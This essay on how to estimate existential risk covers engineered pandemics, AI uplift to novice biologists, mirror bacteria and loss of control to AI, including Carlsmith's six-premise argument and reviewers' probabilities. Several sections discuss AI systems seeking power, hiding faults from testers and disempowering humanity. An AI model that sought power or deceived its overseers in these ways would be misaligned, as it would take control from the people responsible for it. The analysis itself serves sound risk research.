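The probability of a catastrophe at a given level of capability is hard to judge all at once, so authors often divide the catastrophe into steps that must all happen. Joseph Carlsmith's model of the risk from AI, for example, multiplies the probabilities of six conditions. Multiplying is valid as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But the product shrinks quickly. Six steps at 80 percent each give 26 percent, and six at 50 percent give 1.6 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look improbable by dividing it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability.

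The most serious error is to treat the steps as less connected than they are. Suppose that a catastrophe requires five steps. If AI is hard to control, each step has a 90 percent chance of happening, and if AI is easy to control, each has a 10 percent chance. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely would give any single step 50 percent, and multiplying five of these gives 3.1 percent. The correct answer is

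(0.5 × 0.9^5) + (0.5 × 0.1^5) = 0.295

or almost 30 percent. Once one step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the next step deserves 82 percent, the one after that 89 percent, and the last two about 90 percent each. Few people revise their numbers that far. To do so, they have to imagine that events have already surprised them and then change the general beliefs that led them to expect something else.

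A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 essay, assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence by 2070. It sorts possible disasters into 16 scenarios, according to how intensely developers compete, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether their goals match human ones. For each scenario, the authors judged how likely it was to involve loss of control and whether humanity could recover. They estimated a 5.7 percent probability of existential catastrophe through loss of control and 6.0 percent through other routes, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear wars that AI makes more likely.

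An estimate based only on loss of control would have missed half of that total. But the even split is a judgement, and the authors say they had less time than they wanted to test their claims. The scenarios also only divide up a 26 percent probability of some AI-related disaster, which comes largely from forecasts on the website Metaculus. Omitted routes matter less when the steps in a chain are almost necessary for a catastrophe. Adding routes can also exaggerate a risk, just as adding steps can understate it. Ten independent routes at 2 percent each give a total of 18 percent, but raising each by 3 percentage points brings the total to 40 percent.

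Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages are misleading when the conditional probabilities of the steps are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 percent, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent. To see why an average can look strange, suppose that two independent steps are each equally likely to have a probability of 1 percent or 99 percent. Their product is below 1 percent in three cases out of four and 98 percent in the fourth. The risk is probably below 1 percent, but the average is 25 percent, which is still the right guide to spending on prevention.

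Someone who gives a single number, such as "3 percent", without setting out the steps has still made assumptions about when the technology will arrive, whether defences will work and how these things are connected, and may have made the same mistakes. Writing the steps down lets a critic point to the 50 percent that should have been 82. The claim that long chains give answers that are too low also rests more on arguments like those above than on a record of past estimates and their outcomes. A sensible precaution is to make one estimate with steps and another without, and to look for a mistake if they differ greatly.

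## Estimating the risk from synthetic biology

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the risk from synthetic biology in three ways, using expert opinion, laboratory accidents and past attacks. Its estimates for a century range from about 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, all lower than Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Much of the disagreement is about how often a very bad pandemic would destroy humanity's prospects, and there is almost no data on that.

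### Three models of extinction by engineered disease

Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted to know whether preventing human extinction from disease is good value compared with ordinary biosecurity spending. They needed only the order of magnitude of the risk to answer this, and they describe their figures as initial guesses.

The paper's first model is a survey. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 2 percent for the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and 0.05 percent for natural pandemics. The survey's main advantage is that participants estimated the risk of extinction directly. But it was informal, nobody had checked the participants' calibration, and people who attend such a conference may worry about catastrophes more than other experts do. The paper's results table gives a range of 0.05 to 2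 percent for this model, but the lower figure is the estimate for natural pandemics.

The second model starts from research on potentially pandemic pathogens, which are germs that spread easily among people and often kill them. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, assessed this research for the US government in 2015. It estimated that accidents in American laboratories had a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance per year of starting a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double these figures to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon considered about as serious. They multiply by four because they assume that only a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. Finally, they assume that 1 in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe. At the upper end, this gives

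0.1% × 2 × 4 × 1/10,000 = 0.00008% per year

or 0.008 percent per century. The lower end is 0.00016 percent per century.

The first number in this calculation comes from Gryphon's report of about a thousand pages, but the last, the chance that a pandemic would be existential, is a guess that Millett and Snyder-Beattie call "somewhat arbitrary" and excessively conservative. Gryphon's analysis doesn't help much in improving that guess, because the largest death toll it considers is 80 million, about 1 percent of humanity. If 1 in 100 of the pandemics in this calculation were existential, the upper estimate would rise to 0.8 percent per century.

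The third model extrapolates from past violence. Deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons that factor is about three, and the probability that an attack kills more than *x* people is about *x*^(−0.5). For 5 billion deaths, that is

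(5,000,000,000)^(−0.5) = 0.000014

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack per year and suppose that 1 in 10 attacks of this size would eventually lead to extinction, which gives a risk of 0.014 percent per century. A similar calculation for war uses 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, for which the exponent is −0.41. It assumes that a new war starts every two years and that biological weapons are responsible for a tenth of the wars that kill over 5 billion people, and it gives 0.005 percent per century. The paper presents the two results as the ends of a range. But terrorism and war are separate dangers, so the model's total should be their sum, 0.019 percent.

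| Model | Starting evidence | Chance that the event becomes existential | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Opinions at a 2008 conference | Included in the answers | 2% (by 2100) |
| Laboratory research | Estimated accident rates | 1 in 10,000 pandemics | 0.00016–0.008% |
| Terrorism | Deaths in past attacks | 1 in 10 attacks with over 5 billion deaths | 0.014% |
| War | Deaths in past wars | 1 in 10 biological wars with over 5 billion deaths | 0.005% |

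The terrorism result is sensitive to its assumptions. An exponent of −0.6 instead of −0.5 would make an attack that kills 5 billion people nine times rarer, and −0.4 would make it nine times more common. The formula also assumes that every attack kills at least one person. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents that Gryphon counted between 1972 and 2014, only the American anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. Counting only lethal attacks, at about one every 42 years, would lower the result by a factor of about 40.

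The survey gives a much higher estimate mainly because its participants could consider future technology. In the other models, attacks, wars and accidents continue at past or present rates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that these models omit technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons, which they consider the main source of future risk. This omission makes the low estimates conservative in one respect, but they are not lower bounds, because some of the guesses behind them could be too high.

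Someone unsure which model to trust can average their estimates, weighted by confidence in each. With 10 percent confidence in the survey's 2 percent and 90 percent confidence in a figure of 0.01 percent, the average is 0.21 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the survey. Millett and Snyder-Beattie similarly warn that uncertainty about a very small risk is no reason for reassurance. But this also means the final estimate depends mostly on how much one trusts an informal poll.

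### What separates a severe pandemic from an existential one

To cause extinction directly, a disease would have to infect almost everyone and kill almost everyone it infected. If it infected 99 percent of 8 billion people and killed 99 percent of those infected, about 160 million people would survive. To leave only 10,000 survivors, it would have to kill all but 1 in every 800,000 people.

Lethality can also limit spread. A germ that kills its hosts quickly gives them less time to infect others, so natural selection often works against the deadliest strains. This trade-off is weaker for diseases like HIV, which people can pass on for years before becoming seriously ill. Rabies kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, and the 1918 flu reached almost every human community, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that no known disease combines the worst levels of transmission, lethality, global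 reach and resistance to treatment. They think natural evolution is unlikely to produce such a combination, but that biotechnology might. Natural selection would still act on an engineered germ once it began to spread, but perhaps too slowly to save many people.

Some people would be hard to reach because they live on remote islands or in other isolated places, and others would have rare genetic resistance. Disease has driven amphibian species extinct, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention only one mammal, a rat species on Christmas Island. Some human populations have come close to extinction. The Western Abenaki lost 98 percent of their people after Europeans brought several new diseases to North America. Losing the same proportion of today's world population would still leave about 160 million survivors.

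People can also act to limit a pandemic once it has begun. Measures such as restrictions on movement and contact in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have reduced COVID-19 cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020, and vaccines followed within a year. A much deadlier disease would give people a stronger reason to isolate, although it might also kill or frighten away the workers who keep hospitals and power stations running. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that better health systems would reduce deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20 percent but the risk of extinction by only 1 percent, because an attacker who wanted to cause extinction would probably try to defeat medical defences.

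A pandemic that left many survivors would be an existential catastrophe only if they never rebuilt civilization. European civilization survived the Black Death, which gives some reason for optimism. Ord puts the existential risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 per century, and he thinks most of it comes from a worldwide collapse followed by a failure to recover. But nobody has observed how modern societies would cope if they all lost 90 percent of their people at once, leaving no unaffected neighbours to help.

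### Ord's case for 1 in 30

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, goes through Ord's argument almost passage by passage. Ord begins with the pace of progress, writing that the cost of sequencing a genome had fallen by a factor of 10,000 since 2007 and that he saw no fundamental obstacle to further advances. As biological techniques become cheaper, more people can use them, including some who may want to cause a catastrophe. Ord's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with several thousand members, some of whom had advanced skills in chemistry and biology. It killed 22 people with chemical weapons and tried and failed to make an anthrax weapon.

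States are a further concern. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories and had lethal accidents with smallpox and anthrax. Ord says there is no evidence that anyone in such a programme tried to make a disease that would threaten all of humanity. But he thinks a government might want such a disease as a deterrent, much as governments now keep nuclear weapons.

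Ord does not expect existing rules to prevent this. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, has no effective way to check whether countries comply. Millett and Snyder-Beattie reported in 2017 that the treaty's support unit had three people and cost less than $1 million a year, while the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. Companies that make DNA to order often check for dangerous requests, but these checks are voluntary and cover only about 80 percent of orders.

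### Thorstad's objection and the replies

Thorstad accepts most of these facts but denies that they justify a risk estimate of 1 in 30. Ord shows that laboratory escapes could start a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 flu, but nobody thinks a pandemic of that size has a 1 in 30 chance of ending humanity's prospects. The Soviet programme was large, but one leading expert concluded that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of even one battle. A state that wants a deterrent can use nuclear weapons, which are easier to aim.

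Thorstad says Millett and Snyder-Beattie are also wrong to claim that the cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity. Even if the claim were true, it would show only that some groups have the motive. Ord also needs to show that biotechnology will give them the means. Thorstad quotes a study of synthetic biology by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who say an actual attack would probably use an imperfect strain and crude methods, and would kill far fewer people than in the scenarios that worry the public.

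The best reply comes from Steven Byrnes, who points out in a comment on Thorstad's post that Ord's estimate covers the rest of the century, and amateur biology in 2085 may be far more powerful than in 2023. There could be no direct evidence of that danger now, even if it were certain to arrive. The Soviet record is limited in the same way, because it shows only what scientists could do with the tools of the 1980s. Vasco Grilo, who had reposted the essay, answers that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, so the net effect is unclear. He expects the risk to rise but finds it hard to see how Ord gets from these trends to about 3 percent.

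Thorstad also claims that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's figure. One commenter looked up the support for this in an earlier part of the series and found two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four experts. Another pointed out that specialists in a forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1 percent. That is lower than Ord's estimate but about 70 times the terrorism model's result, and it excludes catastrophes short of extinction.

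Thorstad's objection succeeds against Ord's argument as written, since Ord's evidence stops well short of an existential catastrophe. The objection doesn't show that the risk is low, only that Ord hasn't explained the remaining steps. Suppose there is an even chance that someone develops a pathogen capable of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and an even chance that someone then releases it. To reach Ord's 1 in 30, the release would have to cause one about 13 percent of the time. Readers can't tell whether Ord would accept these numbers, so they don't know which to dispute.

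### How much AI helps people do dangerous biology

AI could hasten the wider access that worries Ord by giving expert advice to people with little training. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the early research and found much of it speculative or methodologically weak. The available studies did not suggest that AI models at the time posed an immediate risk. Researchers have since produced better evidence, including a large forecasting study and a randomized trial.

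*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* presents forecasts from 46 experts, of whom 78 percent had doctorates and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained certain abilities. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25 percent. The experts expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk, lowering the estimate to 0.4 percent if AI companies made their safety restrictions harder to evade and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders.

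Although the study is about much smaller disasters, its baseline helps show where the terrorism model and Ord disagree. At one attack per year, the power law implies a 0.32 percent annual chance of an attack killing more than 100,000 people. That is close to the experts' estimate of 0.3 percent for epidemics of that size, though their figure also includes accidents. The power law implies that only about 1 in 220 events of that size would kill over 5 billion people. If a tenth of those led to extinction, about 1 in 2,200 of the epidemics would be an existential catastrophe.

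Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 per century is equivalent to a constant annual hazard of 0.034 percent. If the danger stayed at the experts' baseline, about 1 in 9 human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths would have to be existential catastrophes to produce that hazard. Even the higher figure of 1.5 percent per year, combined with the power law, gives only 0.07 percent per century, about a fiftieth of Ord's estimate. For his estimate to be right, either later decades must be much more dangerous than 2028, or large engineered epidemics must be far more likely to grow than the power law implies. The second possibility deserves some weight because a contagious disease can keep spreading after an attack, and most of the past attacks and wars on which the power law is based did not spread that way.

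Most of the forecasters thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast then implied an estimate of 1.5 percent. But when the same institute later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak, also in 2028, the median estimate was again 0.3 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The two panels may have differed in other ways, but people may also give a hypothetical test result more weight than a real one.

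There is good reason to doubt that test results carry over to the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet without AI models, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together represent building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

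In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The participants with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks and got further through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis that combined the tasks put the improvement at about 1.4-fold for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

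The trial had only nine successes, too few to detect a moderate effect on the main outcome. The data are compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, and much weaker evidence against a small one. It can't be applied directly to newer models or to trained biologists. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which many would-be attackers would lack, but they had only eight weeks.

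The results still surprised forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the 77 people in the later survey had expected 27 percent of the group with AI to succeed. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The forecasters expected only 11 percent of the group with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2030.

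AI developers also test their own models and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safeguards. They compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protection. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold is evidence of how capable the technology has become, but not of how likely a catastrophe is at that level. If a model falls short of a threshold, its successors may still cross it.

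### Mirror life

In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) against creating bacteria from mirror-image molecules. The warning brought wide attention to a danger missing from most earlier estimates. Many molecules in living things come in two forms that differ like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would reverse both.

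Immune systems recognize many germs by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape much of the body's defence. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also fail to control them. Adamala and colleagues say they can't rule out a mirror bacterium that spreads through many ecosystems and causes lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them were sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They now think that nobody should create them unless strong evidence of safety appears.

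If they are right, several obstacles that make extinction by pandemic unlikely would offer less protection. The bacteria could live in soil and water and would not need to pass from person to person, so even remote islands might not be safe. They could also kill crops and livestock. Medicines might protect some people, but Adamala and colleagues doubt that anyone could apply countermeasures across whole ecosystems. Small disasters might not provide a warning either. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that prevention must come before the first mirror organism exists, because containment might be impossible afterwards.

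The evidence that mirror organisms pose a threat is mostly theoretical. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarizes a workshop at which speakers disagreed about the threat and said that significant evidence was lacking. They did not know how well an immune system would respond, whether mirror organisms could find enough food in nature, or whether predators would leave them alone. One speaker suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a self-replicating mirror organism. A forum post, *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, notes that the threat does not extend to mirror viruses, which could not use our cells to reproduce.

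Adamala and colleagues think the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away, and two of them, writing in Think Global Health, give a range of 10 to 30 years. An estimate for this century should therefore include a term for it. If we use made-up inputs of a 10 percent chance that somebody creates a mirror bacterium by 2100 and a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe if they do, the term is 0.5 percent, about 26 times the combined result of the terrorism and war models. We have no data for either input, and the first should fall if governments and scientists act on the warning. Still, the example shows that one newly identified threat can add far more risk than a calculation from past attacks gives. Anyone using Ord's figures would also have to decide whether mirror life belongs with engineered pandemics or with the unforeseen risks, to which he gives another 1 in 30.

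### Counting an AI-assisted pandemic once

An estimator can avoid counting AI-assisted pandemics twice by dividing the possible catastrophes into groups that do not overlap. In a hypothetical example, pandemics engineered without important help from AI have a 1 percent chance of destroying humanity's potential, AI-assisted pandemics another 1 percent, and all other AI catastrophes 5 percent. If no more than one of these can happen, the total is 7 percent.

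Someone who studies biology might report a 2 percent risk, and someone who studies AI might report 6 percent, with both figures including the same 1 percent risk from AI-assisted pandemics. Both would be right about their own subject, but adding their figures gives 8 percent, which counts the shared risk twice. The correct total is 7 percent. Treating the two risks as independent hardly helps, because it subtracts only 2 percent of 6 percent, or 0.12 percentage points, instead of a full point. If each specialist omits AI-assisted pandemics because the other is expected to count them, the sum is 6 percent, which is too low.

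A simple rule is to classify each catastrophe by what does the damage. Every engineered pandemic counts under synthetic biology, whether or not AI helped, and the AI estimate covers catastrophes that AI causes by other means. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* suits this rule because its forecasters gave a single figure for human-caused epidemics and treated AI's abilities as conditions that could change it. The rule fits less well if an AI system that has escaped human control releases a pathogen itself. Many people would call that a loss of control, and an estimator who counts it under AI must exclude it from the biology figure.

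A government deciding how strictly to regulate AI needs to divide the risk differently, because it wants to know how much AI adds. If the annual risk of a large epidemic is 0.3 percent without certain AI abilities and 1.5 percent with them, AI adds 1.2 percentage points. AI could also reduce the risk if it did more to speed up vaccines and detection than to help attackers.

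## Estimating the risk from artificial intelligence

If engineered pandemics are counted under synthetic biology, most of the remaining risk from AI comes from loss of control. There are no past cases to extrapolate from, so estimates depend on arguments about what AI systems will be able to do and whether people will keep control of them. These estimates range from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. The estimators at the two extremes nearly agree about how capable AI will become, but disagree about whether people will keep control of it.

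### Ord's two-step calculation

Ord reaches his estimate of 1 in 10 by multiplying a 50 percent chance that AI becomes more intelligent than humanity by a 20 percent chance that humanity then loses control. In his 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he gave the second figure as "only an 80% chance that we manage to survive that transition".

Ord uses "survive" to mean that people stay in charge of their future. He doesn't claim that AI would cause extinction, because a system that took control might find humans interesting enough to keep alive. They would then live for its purposes rather than their own, which he counts as an existential catastrophe.

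He based the 50 percent on his own knowledge of the field, and it matched earlier surveys of AI researchers and the public. For the 20 percent, he pointed out that the people trying to make AI share human values find the work extremely difficult and aren't very hopeful. Wiblin added that being 95 percent confident in the safety of a powerful invention would be a strong claim when nobody yet knows how it will work.

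Ignorance alone can't justify a high estimate, though. Arden Koehler, the other interviewer, objected that if uncertainty were enough, people should worry most about whatever they understand least. Ord agreed that there must be some specific reason for concern. He is concerned because humans control the planet through their mental abilities, and because a system that pursues a goal has reasons to deceive people and take control from them. He would worry much less about a system that only answered questions, provided nobody could or would turn it into an agent, a system that plans and acts to reach goals. Companies now sell AI agents, which removes most of that reassurance.

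Ord argues that not everyone will refuse to build something so dangerous, because developers will judge the danger differently and those who think it small will go ahead. If ten developers judge independently and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a system is safe, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 65 percent.

Ord doesn't defend his exact figure of 10 percent. He said an estimate of 2 percent would not be very different, since modest evidence can shift an estimate by a factor of five in such an uncertain area. Someone who kept his 50 percent chance of superhuman AI would reach 2 percent by putting the chance of losing control at 4 percent instead of 20.

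### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the question more finely. Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, but the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* describes its contents as his own rough and unstable views.

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He expects that they would often have a reason to seek power, because money, computers and influence help with almost any goal. He thinks this could make them worse than an ordinary industrial accident such as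 nuclear contamination, because they might try to stop people from repairing the damage.

The table lists his six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | What it concerns | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | Capability | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | Demand | 80% | 52% |
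| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | Control | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | Control | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | Control | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | Value of the outcome | 95% | 5.1% |

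Carlsmith leaves some doubt about the second premise because he thinks collections of specialized systems might do most of the valuable work without combining planning with an understanding of power. Some critics have ridiculed the premise because they read this doubt more broadly, as a 20 percent chance that nobody would even try to build AI agents.

Carlsmith is least sure about the third premise. Developers select systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, and they don't directly control or understand the objectives that produce it. But a system's objectives don't have to be perfect as long as it behaves acceptably in the situations it encounters, and developers can limit those situations. Ordinary testing should also reveal many faults, unless the system hides them. Carlsmith considers such deception possible, but only under fairly specific conditions, because the system would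 have to care about being deployed and avoid detection.

He puts the fourth premise at 65 percent because the third already assumes that dangerous systems look attractive. He expects some developers to be less careful than others, and competition to push the careful ones to follow. He leaves the other 35 percent mainly because he hopes smaller failures will have prompted a response before damage reaches $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

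The fifth premise requires a much larger disaster. An AI system trying to disempower humanity might need to hide its activities, break into well-defended computers, and obtain money, factories and human helpers. It would face opposition from people and from other AI systems that still did what people wanted. Carlsmith thinks such an attempt could fail. He also thinks many competing systems could leave humans without power even if none of them ruled the world, just as chimpanzees have no power in a world that no single human rules.

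Carlsmith's premises are easier to compare with Ord's estimate when multiplied in two groups. The first two give 52 percent, close to Ord's 50 percent, and the last four give 9.9 percent, about half of Ord's 20 percent. Almost all of the difference between their totals therefore comes from the chance of losing control once the technology exists. The comparison is only approximate, because Ord's estimate extends 50 years later than Carlsmith's and concerns AI that surpasses humanity as a whole, while an APS system has to outperform the best humans only at some important tasks.

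Carlsmith knew that multiplying six probabilities could make his estimate too low, so he also tried using three: a 65 percent chance that APS systems become feasible, a 35 percent chance that safe ones are much harder to build, and a 20 percent chance that unsafe ones then cause an existential catastrophe. The product, 4.6 percent, only weakly confirms his six-premise estimate, because he was already used to thinking in terms of those premises. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

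In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent, without giving a reason or new figures for the premises. Changes to the first two premises alone can't explain the increase. Setting the first to 100 percent raises the product only to 7.9 percent, and setting both to 100 percent raises it to 9.9 percent. If he was still multiplying the six premises, he must have become more worried about control.

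A later essay by Carlsmith, written after the release of GPT-4, may explain part of the change. He says he now gives less weight to his gut feeling, which had always been more sceptical of the risk than his explicit reasoning. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but the new ones still surprised him when he used them. He concluded that his gut feeling hadn't reflected things he already knew, so his lack of alarm was poor evidence of safety.

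### If capability is close to certain

The first premise looks much more likely in 2026 than it did in 2021, for reasons given below. Treating it as certain and leaving the other five alone gives

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.079

or about 8 percent. This still covers only the period to 2070. If the annual hazard were constant from 2026 onwards, 8 percent by 2070 would become about 13 percent by 2100.

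An increase of this kind can happen even if the original estimate was correct. Carlsmith's 5.1 percent was already a weighted average of 7.9 percent if APS systems become feasible and roughly zero if they do not. Someone who expects a technology to arrive and thinks it carries a small risk should therefore expect to become more worried before finding out whether the danger was real.

Carlsmith points out that nobody should give their estimate of the risk more than a 50 percent chance of ever doubling, or more than a 10 percent chance of ever rising tenfold. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent but would probably say 5 percent after seeing a much more capable AI should therefore raise the estimate now.

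The probabilities of the other five premises should probably change too. In 2021, Carlsmith took some comfort in researchers having 50 years to learn how to control the objectives of AI systems. If APS systems arrive in 2030, researchers will have lost most of that time, and the third premise should be assigned a higher probability. But researchers can now study capable systems directly instead of guessing what they will be like, which could lower that probability.

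Ord's first number has also changed. In 2020, he gave AI more intelligent than humanity only an even chance of arriving within 100 years. In an interview that Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to. If he now thought AI more intelligent than humanity was 90 percent likely by 2120 and kept his 1 in 5 for losing control, the product would be 18 percent. However early the AI arrives, the product can't exceed 20 percent unless he also raises the 1 in 5.

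### Where people with lower estimates disagree

Several people reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities for his premises, including David Thorstad, who also criticized Ord's figure for engineered pandemics; Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance; the philosopher David Wallace; and the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. The column numbers refer to the six premises.

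| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | not given | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

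Wallace's estimate is low because he expected APS systems to take a long time, a forecast that recent progress has made less plausible. If they were certain to arrive by 2070, his other figures would give about 17 percent, roughly twice Carlsmith's 8 percent. He might not accept the 17 percent, because he also suspected that nobody could build such systems without first learning a lot about how to shape their goals.

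Garfinkel's doubts are spread more evenly across the premises. His overall estimate is about 13 times lower than Carlsmith's, and his lower figures for capability and for the difficulty of alignment contribute most to the gap. He thought that developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power, and he distrusted the comparison between training an AI system and human evolution, which gave people desires that nobody had planned. If the first premise were certain, his total would rise from 0.4 to about 1.4 percent.

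Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be feasible, so progress in AI hardly affects his estimate. His estimate is low because he gave the third premise a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the fifth 1 in 200. He wanted a positive argument that AI systems would have reason to seek power, and doubted that humans could lose power permanently. Even raising his probability for the third premise a hundredfold, to 10 percent, would bring the total to only 0.002 percent. To change his conclusion, critics would also have to persuade him that a serious failure could grow into permanent disempowerment.

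Fodor's estimate of 0.05 percent has a similar explanation. Like Ord, he gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving within a century. He then assigned a 10 percent chance to each of three further steps: that an AI would have the power to take over, that it would have a reason to do so, and that it would keep control permanently. If he had assigned just under 60 percent to each step, the three together would have given Ord's 1 in 5.

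Fodor's arguments for these low numbers vary in strength. He says that Hitler and Stalin rose through political skill and existing institutions, not exceptional intelligence. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings power, but Carlsmith includes persuasion and strategy among the abilities in his first premise. Fodor also notes that people often settle for a good enough result, and an AI that did the same might have little reason to seize everything. He doubts that AI control would be permanent because an AI's goals could change, as human goals do. They could, but people without power could not make them change for the better. He also treats the three steps as roughly independent, although an AI capable enough to take over would probably be better at staying in control too.

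Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects both the capability forecast and the claim about motives. He doubts that large language models can lead to human-level intelligence, which bears on the first premise. In a 2019 article that Carlsmith lists among the objections he tried to take into account, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and that a machine need not have it. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on such an urge, because in it an AI system seeks power as a means to some other goal. LeCun would also need to show, contrary to the third premise, that developers can prevent this kind of power-seeking.

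### Where people with higher estimates disagree

Lifland accepts Carlsmith's figure for capability but assigns higher probabilities to almost every later step, which makes his estimate six times as high. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he also objects that Carlsmith's framework may bias people towards low estimates. Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, whereas Lifland would ask what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

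People should give consistent answers to the two questions, but they may not. Suppose that lasting safety requires four things, such as a technical solution and an agreement among governments, and that each has a 70 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is then 24 percent. Someone who started from this list would be much more pessimistic than someone who multiplied the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises, even if they knew the same facts. However, the 76 percent chance of failure can't simply replace Carlsmith's 5 percent, because the world could fail to reach lasting safety by 2070 without suffering a catastrophe by then.

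Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate is 65 percent. The difference is consistent with his worry that long chains of steps give estimates that are too low. Carlsmith says his own product is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, because one could happen even if some of the six premises are false. For example, people might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives to do so. He would add only a percentage point or two for these cases.

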